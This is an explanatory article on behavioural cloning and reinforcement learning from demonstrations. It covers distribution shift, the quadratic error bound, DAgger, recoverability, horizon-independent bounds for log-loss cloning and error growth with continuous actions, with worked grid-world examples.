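# Starting Reinforcement Learning from Human Demonstrations, and Why Demonstrations Are Not a Full Policy

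## Policies, demonstrations and behavioural cloning

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trying it and receiving a numerical score for the results. In imitation learning, another branch, the program learns from records of someone else doing the task. Engineers often combine the two by first training the program to copy a human instructor, then using RL to improve it. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes this as standard practice in fields from robotics to language.

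An instructor who demonstrates a task produces a few paths through a large space of situations. The program needs a rule for every situation it may get into, including those its own mistakes lead to. Much of the field's theory and practice concerns this difference.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, explains the vocabulary with a rabbit on a two-by-two grid. The rabbit starts in the lower left square, A. Square B is east of A, D is north of B, and C is north of A. Moving to B gives a reward of 0, moving to D, which holds a carrot, gives +10, and moving to C, which is hazardous, gives −100.

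A *state* is the situation in which the learner must act. For the rabbit it is the square; in other tasks it may be a board position, a camera image or the text so far. An *action* is something the learner can do there, such as moving north. The *reward* is a number that follows each action. A *trajectory*, or path, is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the task, and the *horizon* is the number of steps in the run. The *return* is the sum of the run's rewards, usually with each later reward multiplied by a further factor γ below 1 so that distant rewards count for less. In Santana's sample run, the rabbit goes east, north and then west. With γ = 0.9, these moves give a return of 0 + 9 − 81 = −72, whereas stopping at the carrot gives 9.

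A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. With four squares and four moves per square, there are 4^4 = 256 deterministic policies, which always give the same move in the same square. A good policy moves the rabbit east in A, north in B and east in C. It must include a move for C even though a rabbit that starts in A and follows the policy never reaches C.

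Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, and nobody supplies it with a list of correct moves. A *policy gradient* is a direction of change in the policy's parameters, estimated from the learner's own runs, that makes actions with a high return more probable and actions with a low return less so. A *critic* is a second learned function that estimates the return to expect from each state, so that each update can depend on whether an action turned out better or worse than expected there. For a single step the update is

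θ ← θ + α (G − v(s)) ∇ ln π(a | s)

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, α for a small step size, G for the return that followed the action and v(s) for the critic's estimate.

### The cloning objective

A *demonstration* is a trajectory that the instructor produces. (Theory papers usually call the instructor the "expert" or the "demonstrator".) *Behavioural cloning* is supervised learning on demonstrations: the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines it as learning a mapping from states directly to actions, without an explicit model of the reward. The engineer cuts the demonstrations up into separate pairs (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on, each holding a state the instructor visited and the action the instructor took there, and then searches for the parameters that maximise

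ln π(a₁ | s₁) + ln π(a₂ | s₂) + … + ln π(a_M | s_M)

over all M pairs. The resulting policy is the *clone*. A pair adds 0 to the sum if the clone gives the instructor's action probability 1, about −0.1 at probability 0.9, and −4.6 at probability 0.01, so training works hardest on the pairs where the clone thinks the instructor's action very unlikely. As Santana points out, the sum treats the pairs as independent, which ignores the connection between one step and the next. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, engineers commonly minimise the squared distance between the clone's action and the instructor's instead. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) applies the log-probability objective to language models, where the action is a piece of text and its log-probability is a sum over the words or word fragments in it; supervised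 fine-tuning (SFT) on written answers is cloning in this sense.

The term ∇ ln π(a | s) appears in both the policy-gradient update and the gradient of the cloning objective. In cloning, the states and actions come from the instructor, and every pair has the same weight. In reinforcement learning, they come from the learner's own runs, and each pair's weight depends on the outcome. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, makes the same distinction between imitation, which fits demonstrated actions, and reinforcement learning, which optimises outcomes.

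The simplest clone is a table of action probabilities for each state. In the version Wagenmaker and colleagues describe, the clone copies the frequencies of the instructor's actions in any state that the demonstrations contain, and picks among all actions uniformly at random in any other state. If an instructor passed a junction ten times and turned left seven times, the table gives left a probability of 0.7. This clone is the best available summary of the data if one assumes nothing about how states resemble each other, because the demonstrations then provide no information about the states they don't contain.

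### One path on a hundred squares

In a grid of ten squares by ten, the learner starts in the lower left corner and the goal is the upper right corner. A move into a wall leaves the learner where it is. An instructor demonstrates a shortest route once, moving right nine times along the bottom row and then up nine times along the last column. These 18 moves label 18 of the 99 non-goal squares with an action.

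On the other 81 squares, any of the four moves is consistent with what the instructor did, so 4^81 deterministic policies (about 6 × 10^48) agree with the demonstration perfectly. Fewer than one in 10^27 of these policies, 2^72 in total (about 5 × 10^21), take a shortest route to the goal from every square on the board.

The table clone will retrace the instructor's path as long as it starts in the same corner and its moves never go wrong. Problems begin when something puts it on one of the 81 blank squares. Santana lists the usual causes: a network too small to copy the instructor exactly, too little data, chance in the environment, noisy sensors, and faults in the demonstrations. The states the learner reaches then differ from those in the training data, which researchers call *distribution shift* (or covariate shift). A mistake leads to unfamiliar states, where further mistakes are more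 likely, so errors can compound over the run.

Real tasks have far more than 99 states (the board game Go has around 10^170 legal positions), and a table is no use when almost no state occurs twice. Engineers therefore use a function learner, typically a neural network, which fills the unlabelled states by generalising from the labelled ones. The question is whether it generalises correctly. Two rules on the grid show how little the demonstration settles:

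- Go up in the last column, and right everywhere else.
- Go right in the first nine squares of the bottom row, and up everywhere else.

Both rules are simple and match all 18 labels, so no measurement on the demonstration can distinguish them. A learner that follows the rule "up in the last column, right everywhere else" reaches the goal from every square. With the other rule, it reaches the goal only from the 18 demonstrated squares. From the remaining 81, it climbs to the top wall and stays there.

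Something similar happens with robots. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained clones to move objects in a simulator, on an endless supply of fresh demonstrations. They gave the clones the same information about the scene and varied only the scale of the numbers, for instance by multiplying the position coordinates by 10. The clones' errors on training and validation data were almost indistinguishable, yet the clones differed substantially in how well they did the task. On one task, Park and Levine also compared the clones' actions with what the demonstrator would have done in the states the clones reached. Disagreement there correlated with failure more closely than validation error did. These results show that a low error is not enough, even with unlimited demonstrations. The demonstrator was a script built to imitate features of human data, so how far the results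 apply to human demonstrations depends on how good the imitation is.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, studied what a diffusion policy does in unlabelled states. A diffusion policy is a popular kind of robot clone that starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a sequence of movements. The training set held 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, one for each of 30 positions on a table. When the cup was between those positions, the robot replayed one of the neighbouring movements almost exactly instead of blending them. It also replayed a training movement when shown a picture of a cat or a dog, although no movement is right for such a picture. The study measured only how closely a movement resembled a demonstrated one, not whether it worked. Replaying the nearest demonstration is often reasonable when the cup has moved by a few centimetres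 and the robot can keep correcting its choice using a camera.

### What a demonstration leaves out

A demonstration omits states the instructor never visited, actions the instructor never tried, ways of recovering from mistakes, and the reasons for the instructor's choices. These gaps need different remedies, so it is useful to distinguish them.

The blank squares are states the demonstrator never visited. More data fill them only if the data cover new states, so a hundred repetitions of the same route still label only 18 squares. Park and Levine describe human demonstrations as very narrowly distributed, as one would expect from people who are good at a task and do it much the same way each time. Gao and colleagues conclude from work on data collection that effort should go to new objects and surroundings once repetition stops helping.

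Even on the 18 labelled squares, the record contains only the actions the instructor took. In the starting corner the instructor went right. Going up would have been just as short, and going left would have meant walking into the wall, but the record contains neither action, nor any rewards that would distinguish them. The table clone gives both probability zero. This is harmless for imitation but becomes a problem when reinforcement learning starts, because a method that learns only from what the policy does gets no data on actions the policy never takes. *Coverage* is how much probability a starting policy gives to the actions that good behaviour needs.

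Demonstrations rarely show recovery from mistakes, because skilled instructors make few mistakes to recover from. Gao and colleagues warn that successful episodes alone may not teach recovery. One simple response is to add noise. *Accelerating Visual Policy Learning with Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (2026) pairs noisy copies of each demonstrated state with the original action, and notes that the copies widen the range of observations without supplying the actions needed for recovery. For example, if a copy places a car half a metre too far left but the label is still "straight ahead", the clone learns to keep driving straight instead of steering back. Park and Levine had their script make occasional mistakes and recover from them, so that the data contained some corrections. In *interactive imitation*, the learner acts, and the instructor labels the states it reached with the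 action it should have taken. The standard algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), adds these labels to the old data, trains a new policy on everything, and repeats, so the instructor must stay available.

Santana notes that when a person steers a robot by joystick, the recording captures states and actions but not the decision process behind them. The instructor on the grid may have gone right because the goal lay that way, because a wall is easy to follow, or out of habit. All of these reasons produce the same 18 moves. If someone moves the goal to the middle of the top row, these reasons would lead to different moves, but a clone of the old moves still walks to the old corner.

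A demonstrator's reason for an action sometimes depends on things no sensor picks up. In *Learning From Demonstration*, a 1996 study of how to start reinforcement learning from a human instructor, Schaal had people balance a pole in front of a robot's cameras. People balancing a pole rely partly on internal state, such as memory of their recent movements, and Schaal found that fitting a policy to the visible variables could easily produce one that drops the pole. A clone can also learn to base its actions on the wrong information. When Park and Levine gave clones recent observations as well as the current one, the clones matched the data more closely but performed worse. One possible explanation, which they leave open, is *causal confusion*. Successive actions resemble each other, so a clone can score well in training by repeating its previous action, regardless of the current observation.

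### Clone first, then reinforce

The two-stage recipe runs as follows.

1. The instructor performs the task a number of times, and the engineers record the states and actions.
2. The engineers fit a policy to the recorded pairs with the cloning objective.
3. They copy the clone's parameters into the policy that reinforcement learning will train.
4. The policy acts, the reward scores its runs, and the algorithm updates the policy and, where the method has one, the critic. This step repeats until performance stops improving or the budget runs out.

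In the basic version the critic starts untrained, because "Imitation teaches actions but not values" (Khan, Dixit and colleagues, 2026, *The Blindfolded Controller*). Many systems also add a *KL penalty* in step 4, which penalises the policy for moving its action probabilities away from those of a reference policy, often the clone. Gao and colleagues say that this limits drift but doesn't guarantee that the policy will keep what it learned from the instructor.

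The main reason for taking the trouble is that learning from scratch may almost never meet a reward. Suppose that the grid gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and that each run ends after 18 moves. There are 48,620 shortest routes, and a policy that moves at random follows any particular one with probability 1/4^18. It therefore reaches the goal about once in 1.4 million runs. In all the other runs the return is zero, and a policy gradient has nothing to work with. A clone that gives each demonstrated move a probability of 0.9 walks the whole path with probability 0.9^18, or about 0.15, so that roughly one run in seven brings a reward. The clone need not be good. It has to succeed often enough for the reward to start doing its work. (A longer horizon would help the random policy on a board this small, though the advantage fades quickly as the task grows.)

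Khan and colleagues measured this effect in two simulated tasks in which the learner must find its way through a chain of rooms. They used PPO, a common policy-gradient method that has a critic and limits how far a single update can move the policy. Trained from scratch, PPO never reached the goal in two million steps. With the same settings but starting from a clone of the instructor, it reached the goal in about 98 per cent of evaluation episodes in the smaller task and about three quarters in the larger. In another task, in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, PPO from scratch learned to stand still. The instructor in these experiments was a pretrained model that picked actions from a written description of the scene, not a person, but this makes no difference to the argument about rewards. In both room tasks, the instructor still earned a higher average return than the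 policies that reinforcement learning produced from its clone.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* gives a further reason to start language-model agents with behavioural cloning. Direct RL wastes a great deal of experience in environments with unusual commands, and cloning beforehand teaches the model its role and the required output format.

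Schaal's study gave early evidence that a learner starting from a cloned policy can still have much to learn. In simulation, a motor too weak to lift a pendulum directly had to swing it back and forth until it stood upright, and then hold it there. A learner that started with a policy fitted to five successful demonstrations could swing the pendulum up right away, but it took as long to learn to balance it as a learner that started from scratch. Schaal explained that the method relied on estimating the value of states, which is accurate only if the learner explores the state space densely; demonstrations would speed this up only if they covered a large part of that space, and five did not.

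## Proofs about how a clone's errors grow with the length of the task

An engineer can easily measure how often a clone disagrees with the demonstrations, but predicting how much worse than the instructor it will do over a whole run is harder, because errors can compound. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proved a limit on this gap that grows with the square of the length of the task. If a task is ten times longer, the gap can be a hundred times larger.

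### The quadratic bound

Many papers on this question count costs instead of rewards. A run has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and J(π) is the expected total cost of a run under policy π. The clone's *loss* is its J minus the instructor's. Suppose the instructor always takes the same action in the same state, and let ε_t be the probability that the clone would choose a different action in the state the instructor reaches at step t. The average of ε_t over all T steps is ε, the clone's error rate on the instructor's states, which engineers can estimate from demonstrations held out of training.

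Suppose the clone and the instructor each do a run from the same starting state and with the same luck, so the environment responds identically until their actions differ.

1. Until they first disagree, both are in the same states and pay the same costs.
2. They can first disagree at step t only if the clone would choose differently in the state the instructor has reached by then. The probability of a first disagreement at step t is therefore at most ε_t.
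3. From step t onwards, the clone may pay 1 on every step while the instructor pays 0. With T − t + 1 steps left, this adds at most T − t + 1 to the cost.
4. The loss is therefore at most ε₁T + ε₂(T − 1) + … + ε_T.
5. No multiplier in this sum exceeds T, and the error probabilities add up to εT, so the loss is at most T × εT = εT².

One factor of T is the number of steps at which the clone can make a mistake, and the other is the number of steps a mistake can spoil. A program that labels T separate photographs with error rate ε makes only about εT errors, because a wrong label on one photograph doesn't affect the next. The bound holds for every cost function with values between 0 and 1, so it applies even if nobody has specified the instructor's goal.

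A task with three states is enough to reach the bound, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the clone's cost in this example as

J(clone) = (1 − εT) J(instructor) + εT²

A clone's expected loss can grow with the square of the task length T. Suppose a task has a start state and two rooms without exits. The instructor always enters the good room, where no step adds to the loss. Entering the bad room adds 1 to the loss, as does each step inside it. In the start state, the clone chooses the bad room with probability εT. It copies the instructor perfectly on the other T − 1 steps, so its error rate averaged over the run is ε. A run that enters the bad room has a loss of T, so the expected loss is εT × T = εT². With ε = 0.001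 and T = 100, the clone enters the bad room in one run out of ten and has a loss of 100 in that run, which makes the average loss 10 per run.

### An error rate of one in a thousand

Mistakes usually come at any point in a run, not only at the start. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, explain the bound with a clone that errs with probability ε at every step and gets completely lost after its first error. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and costs the remaining T − t + 1 steps. The expected loss is the sum of these products over all t, which works out at

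T − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^T) / ε

The table compares this clone with one that has the same error rate (ε = 0.001) in a task where the clone loses only two steps to each error and then carries on as before.

| Steps in the task | Expected loss without recovery | Expected loss at two steps per error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | 20 |

When the task lengthens from 100 to 1,000 steps, the number of steps lost without recovery grows 75-fold, and their share of the run rises from about 5 per cent to 37 per cent. The loss can't keep growing at that rate, because a clone cannot lose more steps than the task has, and at 10,000 steps it loses nearly all of them. The growth is quadratic only when εT is well below 1, and most runs in that range contain no error.

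By the same arithmetic, the clone that never recovers can make only about one error in 50,000 steps if it is to lose no more than 10 steps out of 1,000, while the clone that loses two steps per error can make one in 200.

A clone can keep making mistakes even where recovery would be easy for someone who knew that something had gone wrong. Vodrahalli's lecture notes *Imitation Learning* (2017) describe a game with two buttons, 0 and 1, and a picture of one of these digits in each round. In the first round, the correct button is the one in the picture. In later rounds, a picture of 0 means that the correct button is the same as in the round before, and a picture of 1 means that it is the other one. An instructor who never errs can choose each button using the last one pressed, and the clone learns to do the same. But after one wrong press, this rule gives the clone the wrong button in every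 round until a second slip puts it right. Ross and colleagues give a formula for the expected number of mistakes in a similar example, which they credit to Kääriäinen. At ε = 0.001, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 rounds and 284 in 1,000.

The textbook chapter *An Invitation to Imitation* recommends thinking of T as an effective horizon, meaning how long any one mistake can keep doing damage, which can be shorter than the whole task. For example, a task of 1,000 steps that returns to a fresh starting position every 20 steps behaves like 50 short tasks. At ε = 0.001, the bound is then 50 × 0.001 × 20² = 20 steps instead of 1,000.

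### DAgger and recoverability

In the derivation above, ε is the clone's error rate on the instructor's states. Ross and colleagues prove a better bound using η, the clone's error rate on the states it reaches itself. The loss is at most uTη, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the instructor takes over immediately afterwards.

The proof compares runs in which the clone acts for a while and then hands over to the instructor. Two runs with handovers just before and just after step t differ only in who chooses the action at step t. If the clone and the instructor agree on that action, the expected costs are equal. If they disagree, the later handover raises the expected cost by at most u. Moving the handover one step at a time from the beginning of the run to the end turns a run by the instructor into a run by the clone. The probabilities of disagreement at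 each step add up to ηT, so the total increase in expected cost is at most uηT.

The number u measures *recoverability*. Foster and colleagues call it μ and define it in terms of rewards, as the largest gap in expected return between the instructor's action and any other action, with the instructor acting from then on. In the forgiving task from the table, u is 2. In the task with two rooms, u is T because not even the instructor can leave the bad room, so uTη is no better than a quadratic bound. In the button game, u is 1 because an instructor who takes over presses the correct button in the next round. More generally, u stays small if, after a mistake, the instructor can get back within a few steps to the kind of situation it would otherwise have been in.

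To use this result, the learner must train on the states its own actions lead to. Ross and Bagnell's *forward training* does this with a separate policy for every step. The policies for steps 1 to t − 1 act, the instructor says what to do in the states they reach, and the policy for step t learns from those answers. Each policy therefore trains on the same distribution of states it will encounter in use, including those that earlier mistakes produce. But a task with 10,000 steps would need 10,000 policies, and the procedure yields nothing usable until the last one is trained.

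Ross and colleagues' DAgger needs only one policy at a time, starting with an ordinary clone. In each round, the current policy acts, the instructor labels the states it reaches, and the engineers retrain on all the pairs collected so far. The labels do not affect the policy's actions during that run. After a fixed number of rounds, the engineers keep the policy that does best in validation.

On the ten-by-ten grid, a learner that slips from the bottom row onto a blank square gets a label for that square in the next round. The labels come to cover the squares that the learner's mistakes lead to, which may be far fewer than all 81. Keeping the old pairs stops the new policy from forgetting the original route. In another version, the instructor controls some of the actions during the early rounds, because a poor first policy may wander into states that no later policy will visit. Ross and colleagues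 report that giving the learner full control after the first round often works best.

The guarantee covers the best policy from all the rounds, which may not be the last. ε_N is the error rate of the single policy that best fits the labels over all the states collected in N rounds. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of DAgger's policies has a loss of at most uTε_N plus a constant. The proof uses a result from online learning, the study of predictors that are tested again after every update. In the long run, a *no-regret* learner's average error is no higher than that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Each round of DAgger tests the current policy on states it reached itself. If the average error over these tests approaches ε_N, at least one policy must have an error of about ε_N or less on its own states, and the uTη bound applies to that policy.

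The version above assumes unlimited runs in each round and a strongly convex training objective. With a fixed number of runs per round, the proof requires on the order of u²T² rounds. *An Invitation to Imitation* notes that formal results exist only for learners such as linear predictors and kernel machines, though the method works in practice for learners well beyond these. Ross and colleagues tested it successfully on a driving game and on Super Mario Bros.

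ε_N can also be much larger than the original ε, because a single policy now has to fit a wider range of states. In the button game, a learner that sees only the current picture and its own last press has no way of telling whether that press was right. The instructor's labels for identical inputs would then contradict each other, and no amount of retraining would help. There is a practical difficulty as well. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, point out that a person who labels a robot's states has to give quick control commands without seeing them take effect, which is mentally demanding and in many settings impractical.

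### States that appear in no demonstration

Rajaraman and colleagues observe that a clone actually trained on the three-state example reaches zero loss after a single demonstration, because that demonstration contains everything it needs to copy. The example proves that an error rate of ε can produce a loss as large as εT², but it leaves open whether a clone trained on a given number of demonstrations would have such an error rate. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore asked how the loss depends on N, the number of demonstrations, in a task whose S states can be listed.

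These proofs are about the table clone. The instructor may follow a different rule at each step, so the table needs a separate entry for each state at each step. If the instructor is deterministic, the clone can make mistakes only where an entry is blank, so its error rate is at most the probability that the instructor's next run reaches a state and step whose entry is blank.

If the instructor is in a certain state at step t with probability p, all N demonstrations miss that state at that step with probability (1 − p)^N, so it contributes p(1 − p)^N to the expected error rate. This contribution is small for common states, which the data almost certainly contain, and for extremely rare ones, which the clone will hardly ever encounter. It is largest at p = 1/(N + 1), when the state is expected to appear about once in the whole data set. Rajaraman and colleagues show that S states together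 contribute at most 4S/(9N). Putting this error rate into the εT² bound gives a loss of the order of T²S/N, often written H²S/N with H for the horizon.

For a task with 100 states and 100 steps, 100,000 demonstrations guarantee an expected loss of no more than about 4.4 steps. If the task grows to 1,000 steps, the same guarantee takes ten million demonstrations. (For an instructor who sometimes varies its actions, Rajaraman and colleagues prove a similar bound with an extra factor of log N.)

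No other method that works from demonstrations alone can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Rajaraman and colleagues prove this with a family of tasks that have one common state, S − 2 rare states and a dead end. At each step, each rare state comes up with probability 1/(N + 1), the frequency that does the most harm. The instructor's action leads to a fresh random draw of the next state. Every other action leads to the dead end, where the learner earns nothing for the rest of the run. In a state that appears in none of the demonstrations at that step, the learner has no information about which action is right, so it has to guess, whatever algorithm it uses. These guesses give it an error rate of the order of S/N.

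Asking the instructor for labels during the learner's own runs does not help here. A learner that departs from the instructor's advice falls into the dead end and learns nothing more in that run, so it learns most by following the advice at every step. N such runs yield the same information as N demonstrations. This fits with DAgger's guarantee, since a single early error loses nearly all the reward, so u is close to T.

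The comparison depends on how one counts the instructor's work. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts labelled states instead of whole runs, so a demonstration of 1,000 steps counts the same as 1,000 single labels. Its algorithm STAGGER, a version of DAgger that asks for one label per round, provably beats cloning on this measure if mistakes are easy to recover from. The paper also constructs a task in which starting from demonstrations and then asking for labels considerably reduces the instructor's work.

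The learner can also do better if it knows exactly how the environment responds to each action, because it can then calculate how to recover from a mistake, which the demonstrations alone don't reveal. For this case, Rajaraman and colleagues propose an algorithm that splits the demonstrations into two halves. It copies the instructor in every state that appears in the first half. In the remaining states, it chooses actions so that its runs pass through them about as often as the instructor's runs do in the second half. This reduces the loss to the order of T^1.5 S/N or better.

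The quadratic lower bound depends on the instructor's rule being able to change from step to step, so that knowing the right action in a state at step 5 doesn't help predict the right action in the same state at step 6. Foster and colleagues later proved that if a deterministic instructor uses one rule throughout, the error of a clone trained with the log-probability objective grows only linearly in T.

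### When to expect the worst case

Spencer and colleagues divide tasks into three regimes. They assume unlimited demonstrations, so any error that remains is due to the learner's limitations.

In the *easy* regime, the learner can represent the instructor's policy exactly. With enough data, ε goes to zero, and so does εT² for a task of any length. The advice for this regime is to collect as much data as possible and use a flexible model. Spencer and colleagues found that plain cloning solved the benchmarks then common, and concluded that those benchmarks were too easy to reveal the compounding errors that roboticists meet in practice.

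In the *hard* regime, the learner cannot represent the instructor's policy, perhaps because it lacks some of the instructor's information, so some error is unavoidable. Its mistakes lead to states that the instructor never visits, and the demonstrations therefore don't show how to recover. The loss should then be on the order of εT², unless the instructor can label the states the learner reaches.

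Between these two, Spencer and colleagues place a *Goldilocks* regime, in which the learner cannot copy the instructor exactly but the instructor visits every state at least occasionally. Their example is a self-driving car that receives its last action as an input and learns to repeat it. If a recording has 1,000 frames and the driver switches between brake and throttle ten times, a clone that always repeats the last action has an error rate of only 1 per cent, but once it brakes, it never moves again. The recording does include the situation "brake on, road clear", but only for a moment at the end of each stop, whereas the clone may spend the rest of its run in that situation.

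Spencer and colleagues attribute such failures to distribution shift, which feedback from the clone's own actions makes worse. Other researchers attribute them to causal confusion, but Spencer and colleagues argue that the learner in these experiments observes all the relevant variables. Cloning would therefore recover the right rule if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a model able to represent the driver's policy.

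Let C be the largest ratio between how often the clone is in a state and how often the instructor is there. If the clone's error rate is ε on the instructor's states, it is at most Cε on the clone's own states. Substituting Cε for η in the earlier bound limits the loss to uTCε or εT², whichever is smaller. Spencer and colleagues also propose ALICE, a family of algorithms that run the learner in a simulator to see which states it reaches, then correct the training on the existing demonstrations accordingly. Under varying assumptions, these algorithms reduce the loss to the order of εT without further input from the instructor.

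Spencer and colleagues speculate that the Goldilocks regime is relatively common in real applications. The limit on the loss grows with C, which tends to be large when the instructor makes few mistakes. For example, if a clone spends 5 per cent of its time near the edge of the road and the instructor spent 0.05 per cent there, the ratio is 100. If no other state has a higher ratio, C is 100, and with u = 2, ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000 the loss is at most 200 steps. If C is 500, the limit is 1,000 steps, the same as εT².

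## Proofs about when demonstrations alone are enough

The εT² bound starts from the clone's error rate per step. Foster and colleagues instead used the share of runs in which the clone departs from the instructor at least once. They proved that under certain assumptions this share doesn't depend on run length, so demonstrations alone can be enough even for long tasks. Later papers worked out how much worse the results get when the assumptions fail.

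### Counting runs instead of steps

Suppose the engineer chooses the clone from a list of K candidate policies (a *policy class*) that includes the instructor's policy. Suppose also that the instructor always takes the same action in the same state, and that the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R. In the simplest version of the argument, the engineer picks any candidate that agrees with every action in N demonstrations.

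1. For each candidate, let p be the probability that it would choose differently from the instructor at least once during one of the instructor's runs.
2. The candidate agrees with all N demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN).
3. If p is larger than ln(K/δ)/N, this probability is below δ/K. There are only K candidates, so with probability at least 1 − δ no candidate with such a large p agrees with all the demonstrations.
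4. The clone and the instructor are in the same states until they first disagree. The clone therefore departs from the instructor equally often whether one counts over its own runs or over the instructor's.
5. A run without a disagreement earns the instructor's reward, and any other run loses at most R. The loss is at most R ln(K/δ)/N.

The bound does not depend on the number of steps T. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, the clone loses at most 1.8 per cent of R, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000.

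Older proofs bounded the error rate per step at about ln(K)/N and then multiplied it by RT. For this clone, the bound and the multiplication can each be exact, but not both at once. If the clone errs only once in each bad run, its error rate per step is 1.8 per cent divided by T, and multiplying by T gives 1.8 per cent, the share of runs that are bad. If it errs at every step of its bad runs, its error rate per step is 1.8 per cent, and multiplying by T gives too large a figure because still only 1.8 per cent of the runs are bad.

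Real clones are networks that output probabilities, and they seldom fit the data perfectly. Foster and colleagues' main theorem is therefore about the logarithmic loss, the negative of the log-probability objective. The log-probabilities of the actions in a run add up to the log-probability of the whole run, apart from a term for the environment that is the same for every candidate policy. Minimising the loss therefore means looking for the policy whose distribution over whole runs best fits the demonstrations. Standard statistical results limit the distance between that distribution and the instructor's, and from this Foster and colleagues derive that the clone earns at most 8R ln(2K/δ)/N less reward than the instructor.

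The logarithmic loss also tolerates imperfect training better than a plain count of mistakes. If training leaves an avoidable error rate of ε per step in the count, the clone can lose RTε. If it leaves the logarithmic loss too high by ε per run, the clone loses only an extra amount of the order of Rε. (A small excess at every step still adds up over a long run.)

Sharing parameters across steps keeps ln K small. On the ten-by-ten grid, using one rule for all steps gives 4^99 candidates, so ln K is about 137. With a separate rule for each of 18 steps, ln K is about 2,470, and it keeps growing with the length of the task. Rajaraman and colleagues' quadratic lower bound applies when each step has a separate rule. Networks for robots and language almost always share parameters across steps.

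The other condition is that the maximum total reward R stays fixed as the number of steps T grows, as when a win earns a single point. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the loss grows linearly with T. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this linear growth in general, even if it gets expert labels on its own runs and mistakes are easy to repair. DAgger can still have an advantage for particular policy classes.

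### Instructors who act at random

If the instructor varies its actions, the clone has to learn how often the instructor takes each one. A frequency estimated from N observations is typically wrong by an amount proportional to 1/√N, and the loss falls at the same rate. Halving the loss therefore requires four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

Foster and colleagues find that the main part of the loss is on the order of √(σ² ln(K)/N), where σ² measures how much the instructor's random choices affect the return. σ² is zero if the instructor chooses at random only between equally good actions, such as right and up in the starting corner of the grid. It never exceeds R², so if the total reward is fixed, the length of the task again makes no difference. If every step can earn a point, σ² can be as large as T², in which case the number of demonstrations needed for a given loss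 grows quadratically with T. Interactive labels do not remove this growth in the worst case.

### Tests with trained networks as instructors

To test the theory, Foster and colleagues used neural networks as instructors and gave each clone the same architecture as its instructor, so the policy class contained the instructor's policy. They scaled the rewards so that longer runs did not yield more total reward. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure walks, and in the Atari shooting game BeamRider. For a given number of demonstrations, the loss was largely independent of the horizon. In BeamRider it fell slightly as the horizon grew, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more state-action pairs.

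The loss rose slightly with the horizon in a driving game with obstacles, and clearly in a text task where a small language model had to close a series of open brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute the increase to the policy, which has to be more complex for longer strings of brackets. A rough measure of complexity, based on the size of the instructor network's weights, also grew with the horizon. If this explanation is right, longer text can be harder to imitate even when errors don't compound.

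The Walker2d results are also relevant to Park and Levine's finding that validation error can be a poor guide to performance. Validation loss followed reward closely with the logarithmic loss, but with squared error, some clones with about the same validation loss earned quite different rewards. None of these experiments had a human instructor, so they confirm the theorem where its assumptions hold but don't show how often human demonstrations meet those assumptions.

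### Continuous actions

The argument about whole runs gives no useful limit when actions are continuous. If the instructor steers at 3.7 degrees and the clone at 3.70001, they count as disagreeing, so p is 1 for practically every candidate. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, describe a curve-fitting problem in which the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/N while the probability of an exact match stays at zero.

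Simchowitz and colleagues proved that such tiny errors can grow even in a *stable* system, where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. They studied systems that are stable both when left alone and under the instructor's control. For some tasks in these systems, the clone's error in use over T steps is larger than the error achievable on the instructor's states by a factor of the order of 1.05^T, until it reaches a ceiling. This factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

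The result covers every method that learns only from demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning with known costs. It applies when the learned policy depends smoothly on the current state alone and any randomness in the policy is the same in every state.

The core of the proof is a pair of systems that look identical in the demonstrations. The state has two coordinates, x and y, and the action has two parts, u and v. For one choice of constants the systems are:

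- System 1: next x = 1.5x + 0.75y + u, and next y = −0.75x + v.
- System 2: next x = −0.875x + 0.75y + u, and next y = v.

Left alone, both return to zero. The demonstrations start at x = 0, where the instructor in either system plays u = −0.75y and v = 0, which keeps x at zero. The clone copies this, but it also needs a response to other values of x, which no demonstration contains. Suppose it plays u = ax − 0.75y.

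Once a small error moves x away from zero, each step multiplies x by 1.5 + a in system 1 and by a − 0.875 in system 2. The error shrinks in system 1 only if a is between −2.5 and −0.5, and in system 2 only if a is between −0.125 and 1.875. No value of a satisfies both conditions. Whatever the clone does, the error grows by a factor of at least 1.1875 per step in one of the systems. At that rate, an error of 0.001 exceeds 5 after 50 steps.

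In system 1, a clone that does not respond to x (a = 0) fails, even though the system is stable when left alone. The clone copies the instructor's response to y, which cancels the link between x and y that kept x stable.

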